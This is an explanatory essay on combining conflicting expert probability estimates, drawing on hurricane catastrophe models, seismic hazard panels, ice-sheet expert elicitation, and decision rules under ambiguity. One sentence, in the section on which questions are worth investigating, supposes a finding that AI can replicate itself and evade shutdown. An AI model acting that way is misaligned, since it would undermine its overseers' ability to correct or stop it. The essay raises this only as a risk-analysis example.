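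The eight-week debate on AI risk ended with median estimates of 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the skeptics. Averaging these with equal weights (the linear pool) gives about 10%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, gives about 1 to 58, or 1.7%. The 10% figure is higher than any skeptic's final estimate, and the 1.7% figure is lower than any concerned participant's.

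The linear pool suits someone who thinks one camp is right but can't tell which, while the geometric mean is better if they think both camps are measuring the same thing with errors that multiply the odds. The AI dispute seems closer to the first case, since the two camps start from different views of what AI is.

The formulas also respond differently to extreme answers. With two equally weighted analysts, the linear pool can't fall below half the higher estimate, so a single high estimate has a lot of influence. If the skeptics had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the linear pool would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would drop from 1.7% to 0.05%. An estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero. This sensitivity to tiny estimates is a weakness for catastrophes, because the very small probabilities people give depend heavily on how the question is asked.

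### What each formula preserves

Suppose the concerned group's 20% consists of 19% for extinction and 1% for a lasting collapse, while the skeptics' 0.12% consists of 0.01% for extinction and 0.11% for collapse. The linear pool gives 9.5% for extinction and 0.6% for collapse, which add up to the same 10% as before. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.48% and 0.33%, which add up to 0.81%, less than half of the 1.7% it gave for the two together. The result of this method therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes.

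The geometric mean handles new evidence better than the linear pool because its result is the same whether one pools the estimates before or after updating them. Suppose both groups agree that some event is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, and the event happens. The geometric mean rises to 15% in either order. The linear pool gives 53% if one pools first and 36% if one updates first.

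53% is the right answer for someone who initially thought the two groups were equally likely to be correct. The concerned group gave the event a higher probability, so its weight should rise from 50% to about 73%. Updating first and then averaging with the old weights leaves out this increase.

In 1984 the statistician Christian Genest proved that, under fairly general conditions, the only formula with both properties copies a single analyst and ignores the rest. So the choice of formula has to depend on which property matters more for the decision.

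The linear pool and the geometric mean both need weights, which have to be chosen separately. The organizers of the AI debate decided to recruit 11 people for each side, so the equal numbers are no reason to weight the sides equally. Giving the skeptics 90% of the weight lowers the linear pool to 2.1% and the geometric mean to 0.2%.

### When the analysts share their sources

Suppose four analysts start from a 1% chance of a disaster, and each then sees evidence that raises it to 5%. The combined estimate should be 5% if they all read the same report, but 88% if each saw independent evidence. The four individual estimates are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only those numbers can't be right in both.

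Some forecasters try to allow for analysts' separate information by *extremizing*, which moves the pooled probability away from 50%. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, found that this kind of adjustment improved pooled forecasts of geopolitical events. For rare events, it can make the estimate much worse. Squaring the odds in the example turns 5% into 0.3%, although every analyst had seen evidence that raised the risk. The adjustment should instead move the estimate away from the 1% prior, but analysts who don't share a prior have no agreed point to move it away from.

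Shared sources also make an average look more reliable than it is. Averaging four estimates with independent errors of equal size halves the standard error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls by only 21%. The vendors of the Texas hurricane models all rely on the same record of past storms, so an error in that record would carry over into any weighted average of their results.

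### The Texas windstorm association's weights

TWIA has changed its weights for every season since 2021. Murphy's memo lists the earlier schemes. The last column applies each scheme to the same results, the long-term 100-year losses that Aon presented in October 2025, which exclude the cost of handling claims.

| Season | Weights | 100-year loss, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50% Moody's RMS, 50% Verisk | 6.5 |
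| 2022 | 25% for each of the four models | 5.8 |
| 2023 | 100% Moody's RMS | 5.8 |
| 2024 | 75% Moody's RMS, 25% Verisk | 6.2 |
| 2025 | 50% Impact Forecasting, 25% Moody's RMS, 25% Cotality | 5.2 |
| 2026 | 20% each for the highest and lowest models, 30% each for the others | 5.7 |

The weights alone change the answer by $1.3 billion. For 2025, TWIA gave half the weight to the model with the lowest 100-year loss and none to the one with the highest. Its required funding was $6.23 billion including claims handling, according to TWIA's *Texas Windstorm Insurance Association 2025 Catastrophe Year Disclosure to the Commissioner*. Equal weights on the same outputs would have given about $6.86 billion. TWIA may have had good technical reasons for preferring some models, but a committee that sets weights by vendor after seeing the results can in effect choose the final number.

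The 2026 rule makes this harder because it sets weights by rank. The committee can't give a vendor more weight because it likes that vendor's model, and an unusually high or low result has less influence. The model with the lowest result can differ by return period. In the October results, it was Impact Forecasting's at 100 years and Cotality's at 50. The rule doesn't remove all discretion, because the committee members had seen results for a similar portfolio when they recommended the rule.

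TWIA then ran the models on its November 2025 portfolio. TWIA's *Texas Windstorm Insurance Association 2026 Catastrophe Year Disclosure to the Commissioner* gives these 50-year losses:

| Model | 50-year loss, $ billion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk | 4.65 | 20% |
| Moody's RMS | 3.86 | 30% |
| Impact Forecasting | 3.35 | 30% |
| Cotality | 3.24 | 20% |
| Weighted average | 3.74 | |
| With 15% for claims handling | 4.31 | |

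The board adopted the result, $4.3 billion, in February 2026. TWIA planned to cover it with $2 billion from sources set by law and $2.28 billion of reinsurance, including existing catastrophe bonds (TWIA, 2026). Equal weights would have raised the total by about $40 million, while the 2025 weights would have lowered it by about $340 million.

The legislature's decision about how much risk to accept had a larger effect than any decision about which model to believe. Texas required TWIA to have enough money for a 100-year loss until 2025, when legislators reduced the standard to a 50-year loss. On the October 2025 outputs, with the 2026 weights and claims handling included, the change lowers the requirement from $6.6 billion to $4.0 billion.

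### Averaging in Florida

The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses, also sets weights by rank. For 2026 it ranks six models by average annual loss to the fund and weights them 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, according to Paragon Strategic Solutions' *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026). The year before, it used five models and gave the middle one a weight of 50%. The lowest and highest models now together get 10% of the weight, compared with 40% in Texas, so an accurate but unusual model would have much less influence in Florida.

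Private insurers in Florida used to have to choose a single hurricane model when they asked the regulator for a rate increase. Some in the industry worried that this could skew the requested rates, Insurance Journal reports. A 2023 law lets insurers average two or more models that the state's commission has accepted. The average can be weighted or unweighted, according to a Florida Senate summary of the bill. Insurers still may not adjust the accepted models, under the statute reproduced in the Florida Senate's *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (2025).

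Averaging gives insurers more ways to choose a convenient number. Seven accepted models can form 120 combinations of two or more, even without varying the weights. But an average always lies between the highest and lowest estimates in it, so an insurer that wants the highest possible rate would do best using only the model with the highest estimate. Averaging is more useful to an insurer that wants to keep its rates steady when one vendor updates its software.

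### Averaging losses or averaging probabilities

TWIA fixes the return period and averages the losses. It could instead fix the loss and average the probabilities, which is called a linear pool and gives a different answer. Suppose one model puts the 100-year loss at $4 billion and another at $8 billion, and in both the chance of exceeding a loss falls with the fifth power of its size, about as steeply as in Cotality's curve beyond the 1,000-year loss.

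| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-year loss | $4 billion | $8 billion | $6 billion |
| Annual chance of exceeding $6 billion | 0.13% | 4.2% | 2.2% |

Averaging the two models' losses gives a 100-year loss of $6 billion. Averaging their probabilities instead raises the 100-year loss to $7 billion and makes $6 billion a 46-year loss. Someone who thinks each model has an even chance of being right should average the probabilities, because the annual chance of exceeding $6 billion is then equally likely to be 0.13% or 4.2%. The average of those is about 2.2%, so averaging the losses, which puts the chance at 1%, understates the risk.

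Averaging the models' losses and averaging their probabilities give similar results when the models are close together. With equal weights on the October 2025 results, the 1,000-year loss for TWIA is $16.4 billion if one averages losses and about $16.8 billion if one averages probabilities. The gap grows as the models move apart and the curves get steeper, so the choice of method matters most for the rarest losses.

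### Weighting experts by their test results

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, proposed weighting experts by their performance on a test instead of having a committee set the weights. *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) describes his method, the *classical model*. Experts estimate the quantities that nobody knows yet, and also answer test questions about their own field to which the organizers know the answers. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

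These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Let p₁ to p₄ be those expected shares, and s₁ to s₄ the shares observed over N test questions. The mismatch is

I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

The *calibration score* is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it by comparing 2N × I to a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

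An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges. The *information score* therefore measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are, compared with a flat background distribution (or one that is flat on a logarithmic scale) over a range that covers everyone's answers. An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score

Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst usually picks the cutoff that gives the pooled distribution the best score on the test questions, then uses the resulting weights in a linear pool.

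An expert's weight usually depends more on calibration than on information. Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. The first expert's 90% ranges miss the true value twice, once on each side, and the other eight true values split evenly around the medians, which gives a calibration score of about 0.83. The second expert's ranges miss six times, three on each side, which gives a score of about 0.002. Even if the second expert's information score were three times as high, the first would get about 150 times as much weight.

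Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They set the weights using 80% of the test questions in each study and scored the pooled answers on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights on calibration and information combined in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about 1 time in 1,000.

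But the advantage of Cooke's weights came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, they produced about twice as much information as equal weights but worse calibration. That may suit an engineer who wants a useful central range, but narrower ranges that miss the true value more often could be dangerous for someone worried about the tail.

### Ice sheets and the limits of the test

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues applied the method to a possible catastrophe by asking 22 experts how much the melting of Greenland and Antarctica would raise the sea by 2100. They relied on expert judgment because computer models of ice sheets still represent some important processes poorly.

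| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Adding the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers pushes the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise in the hotter case past 2 meters. The experts also judged whether extreme losses in different ice sheets would tend to occur together. Including these dependencies raised the estimates by roughly 15%, an increase an analyst would have missed by pooling the estimates for each ice sheet separately and assuming independence.

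Bamber and colleagues recommended that planners consider a sea-level rise of more than 2 meters this century. The IPCC used their study in its 2021 report, but only for low-confidence projections.

The main difficulty is that test questions need known answers. An expert may be good at estimating recent ice loss and still have no special insight into whether part of Antarctica will become unstable. The test also does not cover anything beyond the 5th and 95th percentiles, so two experts who give identical ranges but differ by a factor of 100 on the chance of an outcome far outside those ranges would get nearly the same calibration score.

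Other critics object to how the method sets its weights. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, argued in 2008 that early comparisons had tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, and questioned whether the advantage would hold on new ones. Colson and Cooke's study partly addresses this. But with only ten or so questions, an expert can lose most of their weight over one or two unlucky answers, and the calibration score treats the questions as independent even when one mistaken belief affects several answers. In some studies nearly all the weight goes to one or two people, so the rest of the panel has almost no effect on the result.

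### Representing the range of defensible views

After the Livermore and EPRI earthquake studies disagreed, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997) that many of the worst problems in such studies come from how people run them rather than from seismology. It proposed four levels of study, from a single analyst reviewing the literature to a full panel with a facilitator.

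A full panel first agrees on which questions matter most and assembles a common set of data. Specialists then present and defend rival models at a workshop. The panel members act as *evaluators*, who must assess all the models fairly, including any they invented. Each member weights the models, sees how the weights affect the calculated hazard, defends them to the others and can revise them. Separate reviewers follow the work from the start so that they can object before the results are final.

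The aim is to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that the informed technical community would hold if it had done the same study. In later guidance, American nuclear regulators refer instead to technically defensible interpretations, because nobody can poll a hypothetical community.

SSHAC's procedure differs most clearly from a weighted average when one expert is far from the rest. In the earlier example of five experts, a single estimate of 1 in 1,000 raised the mean from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 4,800, because weighting the experts equally gave the fifth expert's model 20% of the weight. Under SSHAC's procedure, all five would judge how much support that model deserves. If they each gave it 2%, the mean would be about 1 in 34,000. If the fifth expert persuaded the others that it deserved 50%, the mean would be about 1 in 2,000.

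SSHAC's facilitator tries to create conditions in which weighting the evaluators equally is reasonable, whereas Cooke's method assumes that experts differ in skill and measures the difference. Cooke's method may discard a respectable view because its supporter did badly on the test questions. SSHAC keeps such a view but has no comparable test of the evaluators' skill, even though a whole community can share a mistake. Discussion may also make the evaluators agree more without making them more accurate.

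A SSHAC study can still produce a wide range. The PEGASOS project, which finished in 2004, used a full panel to reassess the earthquake hazard at Switzerland's nuclear plants. The calculated hazard was higher than before and very uncertain, and the plants' operators funded a second project to refine it. A wide result meets SSHAC's standard if the range of defensible views really is that wide, but it is inconvenient for an engineer who needs a design value.

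### What a single number leaves out

The linear pool is 10% if everyone on a panel says 10%, but also if half the panel says 20% and half says 0.12%. In the second case, research that showed which half was right would be very valuable because it would either double the estimate or reduce it to almost zero, but readers can't see this from the pooled figure alone.

Averaging the estimates also hides how risks are connected. Suppose two plants use the same new technology. One camp gives each plant a 20% chance of disaster, the other gives each a 0.12% chance, and both treat the plants as independent. An official who averages the estimates for each plant gets about 10%, and multiplying gives a 1% chance that both will fail. But the first camp puts the chance of a double disaster at 4% and the second puts it at practically zero, so the average is 2%. The official's figure is half what it should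 be because a disaster at one plant would be evidence that the first camp was right about the other.

The $4.3 billion figure for TWIA doesn't show that the models differ on how often the money will run out. Interpolation between the points on Aon's curves for a nearly identical portfolio puts a loss that large at about once every 40 years in Verisk's model and about once every 60 years in Cotality's.

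## Deciding when the estimates stay apart

A decision-maker can often manage without a single agreed probability, because many decisions depend only on whether the probability is above or below some level. Suppose a precaution costs c and would prevent a loss of L. Someone who goes by expected losses should take it when

p > c / L

If the precaution removes only a share r of the risk, the threshold rises to c / (rL).

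The AI debate ended with median estimates of 20% and 0.12%. Both groups should want a precaution that costs 0.05% of the loss it would prevent, and neither should want one that costs 30%. They would disagree about one that costs 1%. A disagreement over probability affects the decision only if the precaution's cost, as a share of the loss, falls between the two estimates, so a small disagreement can matter more than a large one.

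Verisk's and Cotality's hurricane models, for example, differ by a factor of about nine on the chance of a $20.1 billion year in Texas, but only by a factor of about 1.5 on the chance of a $4.3 billion year. Suppose TWIA could buy cover against either loss for 2 cents per dollar. The larger loss has an annual chance of 0.1% in one model and about 0.01% in the other, so the cover would cost more than its expected payout in both. The smaller loss has a chance of 2.5% or 1.7%, so whether TWIA should buy the cover would depend on the model. Insurers pay more than the expected payout to avoid ruin, which lowers the probability at which cover is worth buying, but they can compare the models' estimates with that lower threshold in the same way.

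### Which questions are worth investigating

The threshold also shows how much settling a disagreement would be worth. Suppose the possible loss is $1 billion and an official gives equal weight to the 0.12% and 20% estimates. The average is about 10%, so the official would pay up to about $100 million to prevent the loss. The last column shows how much the official would save, on average, by learning which estimate was right before deciding.

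| Cost of precaution | Choice without more research | Value of learning which estimate is right |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | Take it | 0 |
| $10 million | Take it | $4.4 million |
| $100 million | Take it | $49.4 million |
| $150 million | Decline it | $25 million |
| $300 million | Decline it | 0 |

For the $10 million precaution, there is a 50% chance of learning that the low estimate is right. The official would then save $10 million and accept an expected loss of $1.2 million, a gain of $8.8 million. The expected gain from the research is half of that, or $4.4 million. Such figures are upper limits because real research rarely settles a question completely. Research that could only move the high estimate from 20% to 15% would be worth nothing for this purchase.

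The same test changes which AI cruxes deserve attention. Suppose a precaution makes sense at any risk above 0.5%. Both groups expected to change their estimates very little if AI solved a famous mathematical problem, so learning whether it will do so would not change either group's decision. A finding that AI can replicate itself and evade shutdown would raise the median skeptic's estimate to 1%, which is above the threshold, but the skeptics gave that finding only a 1% chance. If the loss were $1 billion, a skeptic with those estimates should pay up to $50,000 to learn the answer before deciding. A concerned participant should pay nothing, because they would take the precaution anyway.

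### Four rules for the same choice

When research can't settle the disagreement in time, the official needs a rule for choosing. Suppose a coastal authority faces a possible loss of $1 billion. It can do nothing, spend $20 million to remove 80% of the risk, or spend $50 million to remove all of it. The table gives the expected total cost of each option, including protection, in millions of dollars under the same two estimates.

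| Action | If the risk is 0.12% | If the risk is 20% | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.2 | 200 | 100.6 | 150 |
| Partial protection | 20.2 | 60 | 40.1 | 19 |
| Full protection | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48.8 |

**Averaging.** Standard expected utility theory uses a single probability, so the authority first has to average the two estimates. With equal weights, partial protection is cheapest. If the authority gives the low estimate 90% of the weight, doing nothing becomes cheapest, at $21.1 million against $24.2 million.

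Many people object that an average ignores how good the evidence is. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, describes two urns of black and white balls. Someone has drawn a million balls from the first, replacing each, and half were black. Nobody has drawn from the second. On the standard theory, a person who puts the chance of black at 1/2 for both must be indifferent between betting on them, but many people prefer the first urn. Defenders of the theory can reply that thin evidence makes more research worthwhile, but that someone who has to bet now has the same chance of winning either way. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with two critics that existing theories had not shown that preferring the first urn is a rational response to ambiguity.

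Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out *maxmin expected utility* in 1989. The authority judges each action by its expected result under the least favorable model and picks the action for which that result is best. It doesn't need to assign weights to the models. Here the rule selects full protection, which has a worst-case expected cost of $50 million, compared with $60 million and $200 million for the alternatives.

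But this lets the most alarming model in the set determine the decision. If someone persuaded the authority to admit a model with a 60% risk, it would pay up to $600 million for full protection, even if almost no evidence supported that model. Someone else could then propose a model in which the protection itself causes a disaster. The authority could sensibly admit only models it takes seriously, but then most of the decision depends on which models it chooses. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, notes that theorists have paid surprisingly little attention to how large the set should be, or even to whether its size should reflect the evidence or the decision-maker's attitude.

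**The smooth model.** Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less abrupt rule in 2005. The authority gives each model a weight w, calculates the expected cost under each, and minimizes

w₁φ(cost₁) + w₂φ(cost₂)

where φ is a curve that makes high expected costs count more than proportionally. If φ is a straight line, this is the same as averaging. With equal weights, the authority chooses partial protection if φ cubes the costs and full protection if φ raises them to the fourth power. It is hard to see how anyone could defend one of those curves over the other, and the authority still has to choose weights. In the model's favor, it separates how likely the authority thinks each model is from how much it dislikes not knowing which is right. It also limits the influence of fringe models. With fourth powers and 90% of the weight on the low estimate, the authority chooses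 partial protection, and giving the 60% model a weight of 0.1% doesn't change that.

**Minimax regret.** An action's regret is how much more it costs than the best action under the same model. Partial protection costs $10 million more than full protection if the risk is 20%, and $19 million more than doing nothing if the risk is 0.12%. Its largest regret is therefore $19 million, which is lower than the largest regret of either other action.

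The problem is that an option the authority would reject can still change its choice. Suppose it could also develop its own protective technology for $100 million and, if the 20% estimate is right, sell it to other cities for $90 million, for a net cost of $10 million. The largest regret for partial protection then rises to $50 million, while full protection's stays at $48.8 million, so the authority switches to full protection even though it never builds the technology. Most theories of rational choice forbid such a switch. Nehring argues that choices aimed at robustness have to depend on the other available options and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. That helps if one sees regret as a way to limit mistakes, but whoever writes the list of options can still manipulate the authority's choice.

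### Matching the set of estimates to the stakes

Hill proposes that the set of estimates should depend on the decision. Under this proposal, the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it plays a role.

In Hill's model, a decision-maker has several sets of probability distributions, each nested inside the next. The smallest set supports precise claims held with little confidence, such as "the chance of a flood is 25%". A larger set supports vaguer claims held with more confidence, such as "the chance is between 20% and 30%". Hill compares the sets to widening circles of a scientific community. A claim that every leading scientist accepts has some support, and one that every active researcher also accepts has more. A *cautiousness* function assigns a set to each decision, and the set is larger when the stakes are higher. The decision-maker can then apply maxmin, or another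 rule for ambiguity, to that set.

The approach therefore avoids the main objection to maxmin because it keeps extreme models out of minor decisions. Bradley describes choosing the set as a trade-off. A small set gives a precise answer that may be wrong, while a large one protects against error but may justify only very cautious actions, or none.

It can also leave a choice open. In Hill (2016), *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, a decision-maker has no determinate preference between two options when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. They then have a reason to wait if they would lose little by waiting. Otherwise, one of Hill's two suggestions is to decide using only the beliefs they hold with enough confidence.

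### A hurricane policy in Fort Lauderdale

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, applied the approach to an insurance problem that grew out of their work with scientists at a large insurer. The scientists had approached them in 2016 because the insurer was dissatisfied with averaging, according to their *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. Modelers usually average hurricane models by weighting each one by how well it reproduces past activity, but major hurricanes are rare and different scoring rules can give quite different weights. Insurers knew this and sometimes inflated the average, though they had no principled way to decide by how much.

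In the example, an insurer sells one policy that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021. It must hold $100,000 in capital at an annual cost of 5%, so

minimum price = $5,000 + p × $100,000

Ten invented models give values of p from 0.61% to 0.92%, with a weighted average of 0.72%. Roussos and colleagues build the nested sets by starting with the best-scoring model, which gives 0.70%, and adding the others in order of score. A set of up to four models gives low confidence, five to eight gives medium, and nine or ten gives high. At each level the insurer uses the narrowest range available and, following maxmin, prices the policy at the upper end of that range.

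The stakes are fairly high, because this policy is the insurer's whole business, but nobody's life depends on it. Roussos and colleagues rate them at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their insurer requires medium confidence for stakes from 0.6 to 0.9. The first five models range from 0.68% to 0.76%, so the insurer uses the highest, 0.76%. The table also shows the prices from the same formula at the other two confidence levels.

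| Method | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Average doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |
| Low confidence | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Medium confidence | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| High confidence | 0.91% | $5,910 |

Doubling the average gives a probability well above that of any of the ten models, so an insurer that doubles it is charging for a possibility none of them represents. That may be wise if the insurer suspects that all ten share a mistake, but it should say so. An insurer that needs only low confidence, by contrast, would charge slightly less than the average implies.

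Roussos and colleagues also consider 20 policies that share the same $100,000 of capital. The prices become $970 with the average, $1,010 with medium confidence and $1,690 with doubling, so the method matters much more. However, sharing capital works only if the policies are unlikely to pay out together. If all 20 houses were in Fort Lauderdale, one hurricane could require $2 million in payouts.

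### Who sets the confidence level

Hill and Bradley both want to separate facts from values by having scientists decide how much confidence each range deserves and decision-makers decide how much they need. Roussos and colleagues suggest that an insurer should set the required level as company policy, and they would look to political debate to set it for a public decision.

The division is less clear in practice, because someone also has to decide where low confidence ends and medium begins. In the Fort Lauderdale example, high confidence began with eight models. The modelers doubted the eighth, which was built for a different region, so the insurer moved the boundary to nine. At the high confidence level, that would raise the price from $5,860 to $5,910. The scientific reason was good, but an insurer that knew the prices beforehand could have found equally respectable reasons for a boundary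 it preferred.

Some scientific bodies already publish estimates in a suitable form, with a confidence level attached to each. Hill's seminar slides, *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (2025), cite the IPCC's 2021 assessment of climate sensitivity, in which the IPCC had high confidence in its likely range but only medium confidence in its upper limit of 5°C. An official planning a cheap, reversible measure might use the best estimate of 3°C, while one designing a dam to last a century might not rely on the 5°C limit.

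The approach helps much less with AI risk. By the end of the eight-week debate, individual estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 55%, and nobody has a reliable way to rank them. Roussos and colleagues accept that when models are few, unreliable and impossible to rank, even the full range of their results may deserve only low confidence. A high-stakes decision would then require a range wider than any model supports, in the extreme case from 0 to 100%. Combined with maxmin, such a range would justify almost any precaution that didn't carry a similar risk itself. The approach works best when analysts disagree moderately and can say which estimates have more support.

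### From ambiguity to capital and premiums

An insurer's capital gives these ideas a direct price. Under the usual rule, the insurer holds enough that its chance of ruin is no more than some limit θ. Dietz and Walker (2016), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, replace the single probability with a weighted average of the highest and lowest estimates. The insurer holds the smallest amount for which

α × (highest chance of ruin) + (1 − α) × (lowest chance of ruin) ≤ θ

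An α of 1 means the insurer considers only the most pessimistic model, as in maxmin. Dietz and Walker show that, if the set of models is symmetric around a central one, an insurer whose business becomes more ambiguous holds more capital if its α is above 0.5 and less if it is below 0.5.

The earlier example of two models with 100-year losses of $4 billion and $8 billion shows how much α matters. An insurer that wants at most a 1% annual chance of ruin needs $7.0 billion with α = 0.5, $7.6 billion with α = 0.75 and $8 billion with α = 1. Averaging the two losses gives $6 billion, which corresponds to an α of 0.21. An insurer that averages the losses is therefore acting as if it liked ambiguity, probably without meaning to.

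The insurer passes the cost on to its customers. In Dietz and Walker's formula,

premium = expected loss + cost of capital × extra capital the policy requires

At a 5% cost of capital, raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example costs about $28 million a year. A new policy could also reduce the need for capital if the model that predicts the highest losses for it predicts relatively low losses for the insurer's other business. Dietz and Walker mostly leave this case aside, assuming that a model that predicts relatively high losses for one policy does so for all of them. That assumption is reasonable for hurricanes on one coast but less so for an insurer that also covers earthquakes in Pakistan.

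Bradley applies the confidence approach to the same problem by requiring the chance of ruin to stay below the limit under every model in the chosen set. For Texas, if the insurer used all four of Aon's models, it would have to hold $7.2 billion, the 100-year loss in Verisk's model. If its confidence requirement allowed it to leave out Verisk's model, $5.8 billion would be enough.

Differences in caution can also make trade possible. In Bradley's example, an insurer that considers three loss curves needs about $10 million in capital, while a reinsurer that trusts the middle one needs $8 million. The reinsurer can therefore take on the extreme losses more cheaply. The trade is efficient if the reinsurer is just more tolerant of ambiguity. But if the highest curve is right, the risk has moved to a company with too little capital to cover it.

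### What insurers charge when forecasters disagree

*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) tested how insurance professionals respond to ambiguity. Eighty professionals in the United States, nearly two-thirds of them actuaries, priced cover for homes that would each produce a $100,000 claim if a fire, flood or hurricane struck. Each person saw three scenarios, each pairing a different hazard with a different kind of forecast. In one kind, two modeling firms agreed that the annual chance of damage was 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. In the third, one firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%. The table shows the one-year premiums, excluding administrative costs.

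| | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, geometric mean | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood, geometric mean | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane, geometric mean | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All hazards, geometric mean | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |
| All hazards, median | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,925 |

The geometric mean premium was 25% higher for the shared range and 30% higher for the conflicting forecasts than for the agreed 1%. Averaging could explain most of this increase, which Cabantous and colleagues interpret as aversion to ambiguity. The ordinary average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer with no dislike of ambiguity should already charge 25% more. They tried to correct for this, but subtracted an expected loss of $1,125 instead of $1,250. The median premiums support their interpretation better. The median was $1,500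 for the shared range, 20% above $1,250, and $1,925 for the conflicting forecasts, which is 54% above $1,250 and close to the $2,000 that maxmin would give.

Overall, insurers didn't charge significantly more when the two firms disagreed than when they gave the same range. For fire they charged less, and the higher prices for floods and hurricanes could have been due to chance. Insurers also interpreted disagreement differently by hazard. When the firms disagreed about fires, the share of insurers who considered both firms competent fell from 100% to 60%. For hurricanes, just over half found it unusual when the firms agreed on a precise figure. The scenarios were hypothetical, and a third of the participants had less than two years' experience in their jobs, so their prices may not match what companies charge.

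### When the tail decides everything

The threshold test needs a finite value for the loss. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved his *dismal theorem*, which gives conditions under which the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite.

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In one common version of this assumption, it is worth 100 times as much to a society whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if consumption has fallen to a hundredth. The table multiplies these values by two sets of invented probabilities.

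| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance, fatter tail | Product | Chance, thinner tail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

With the thinner tail, each worse outcome adds less to the total, which settles at about 1.1. With the fatter tail, each step adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. The tail in Weitzman's model is fatter still, because nobody knows how variable the outcomes are. A society that followed the calculation would give up almost everything today to guarantee one extra dollar in the worst future.

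William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result requires both a fat tail and a value of an extra dollar that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if the value grew that way, since they accept small risks of death for modest benefits. The reasoning behind the result would also justify unlimited spending on asteroid defense. He also argued that a society can learn that the climate is more sensitive than expected and respond before the worst happens.

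Weitzman accepted that a limit on the value of a dollar would remove the infinity, but pointed out that the answer then depends on the limit. In the table, the total rises from 11 to 111 when the stopping point moves from a hundredth of today's consumption to a thousandth. Nordhaus seems right that the theorem does not justify unlimited spending, but Weitzman also seems right that an assumption about barely imaginable outcomes can determine the result.

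If the loss L were unlimited, the threshold c/L would be zero. The estimates of 0.12% and 20% would then support the same decision, but so would an estimate of one in a trillion. Several catastrophes would have the same claim on a limited budget, so officials would still have to compare them, and the disagreement over probabilities would matter again.

### Policies that can survive being wrong

A decision-maker can also look for an action that does acceptably well under every model, instead of the best action under one. Bradley calls an action *robust* if its expected benefit meets a required level under every probability distribution in the set. If the coastal authority will accept an expected cost of up to $70 million, both partial and full protection qualify. If the limit is $55 million, only full protection qualifies, and at $40 million no option does. The required level is a judgment,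 but many organizations already have one. British insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss.

Some options are robust because the decision-maker can change them later. Suppose a city needs a sea wall. One analyst puts the chance that the sea will rise enough to require a taller wall at 5%, and another puts it at 40%. The table gives costs in millions of dollars, ignoring interest.

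| Plan | Cost now | Later cost if the sea rises that much | Expected total at 5% | Expected total at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 100 | 400 | 120 | 260 |
| Low wall on wide foundations | 130 | 200 | 140 | 210 |
| High wall | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The wide foundations cost at most $20 million more than the best plan under either estimate. The ordinary low wall costs up to $50 million more, and the high wall up to $180 million more. The city doesn't have to decide which analyst is right, as long as it notices the rising sea early enough to build.

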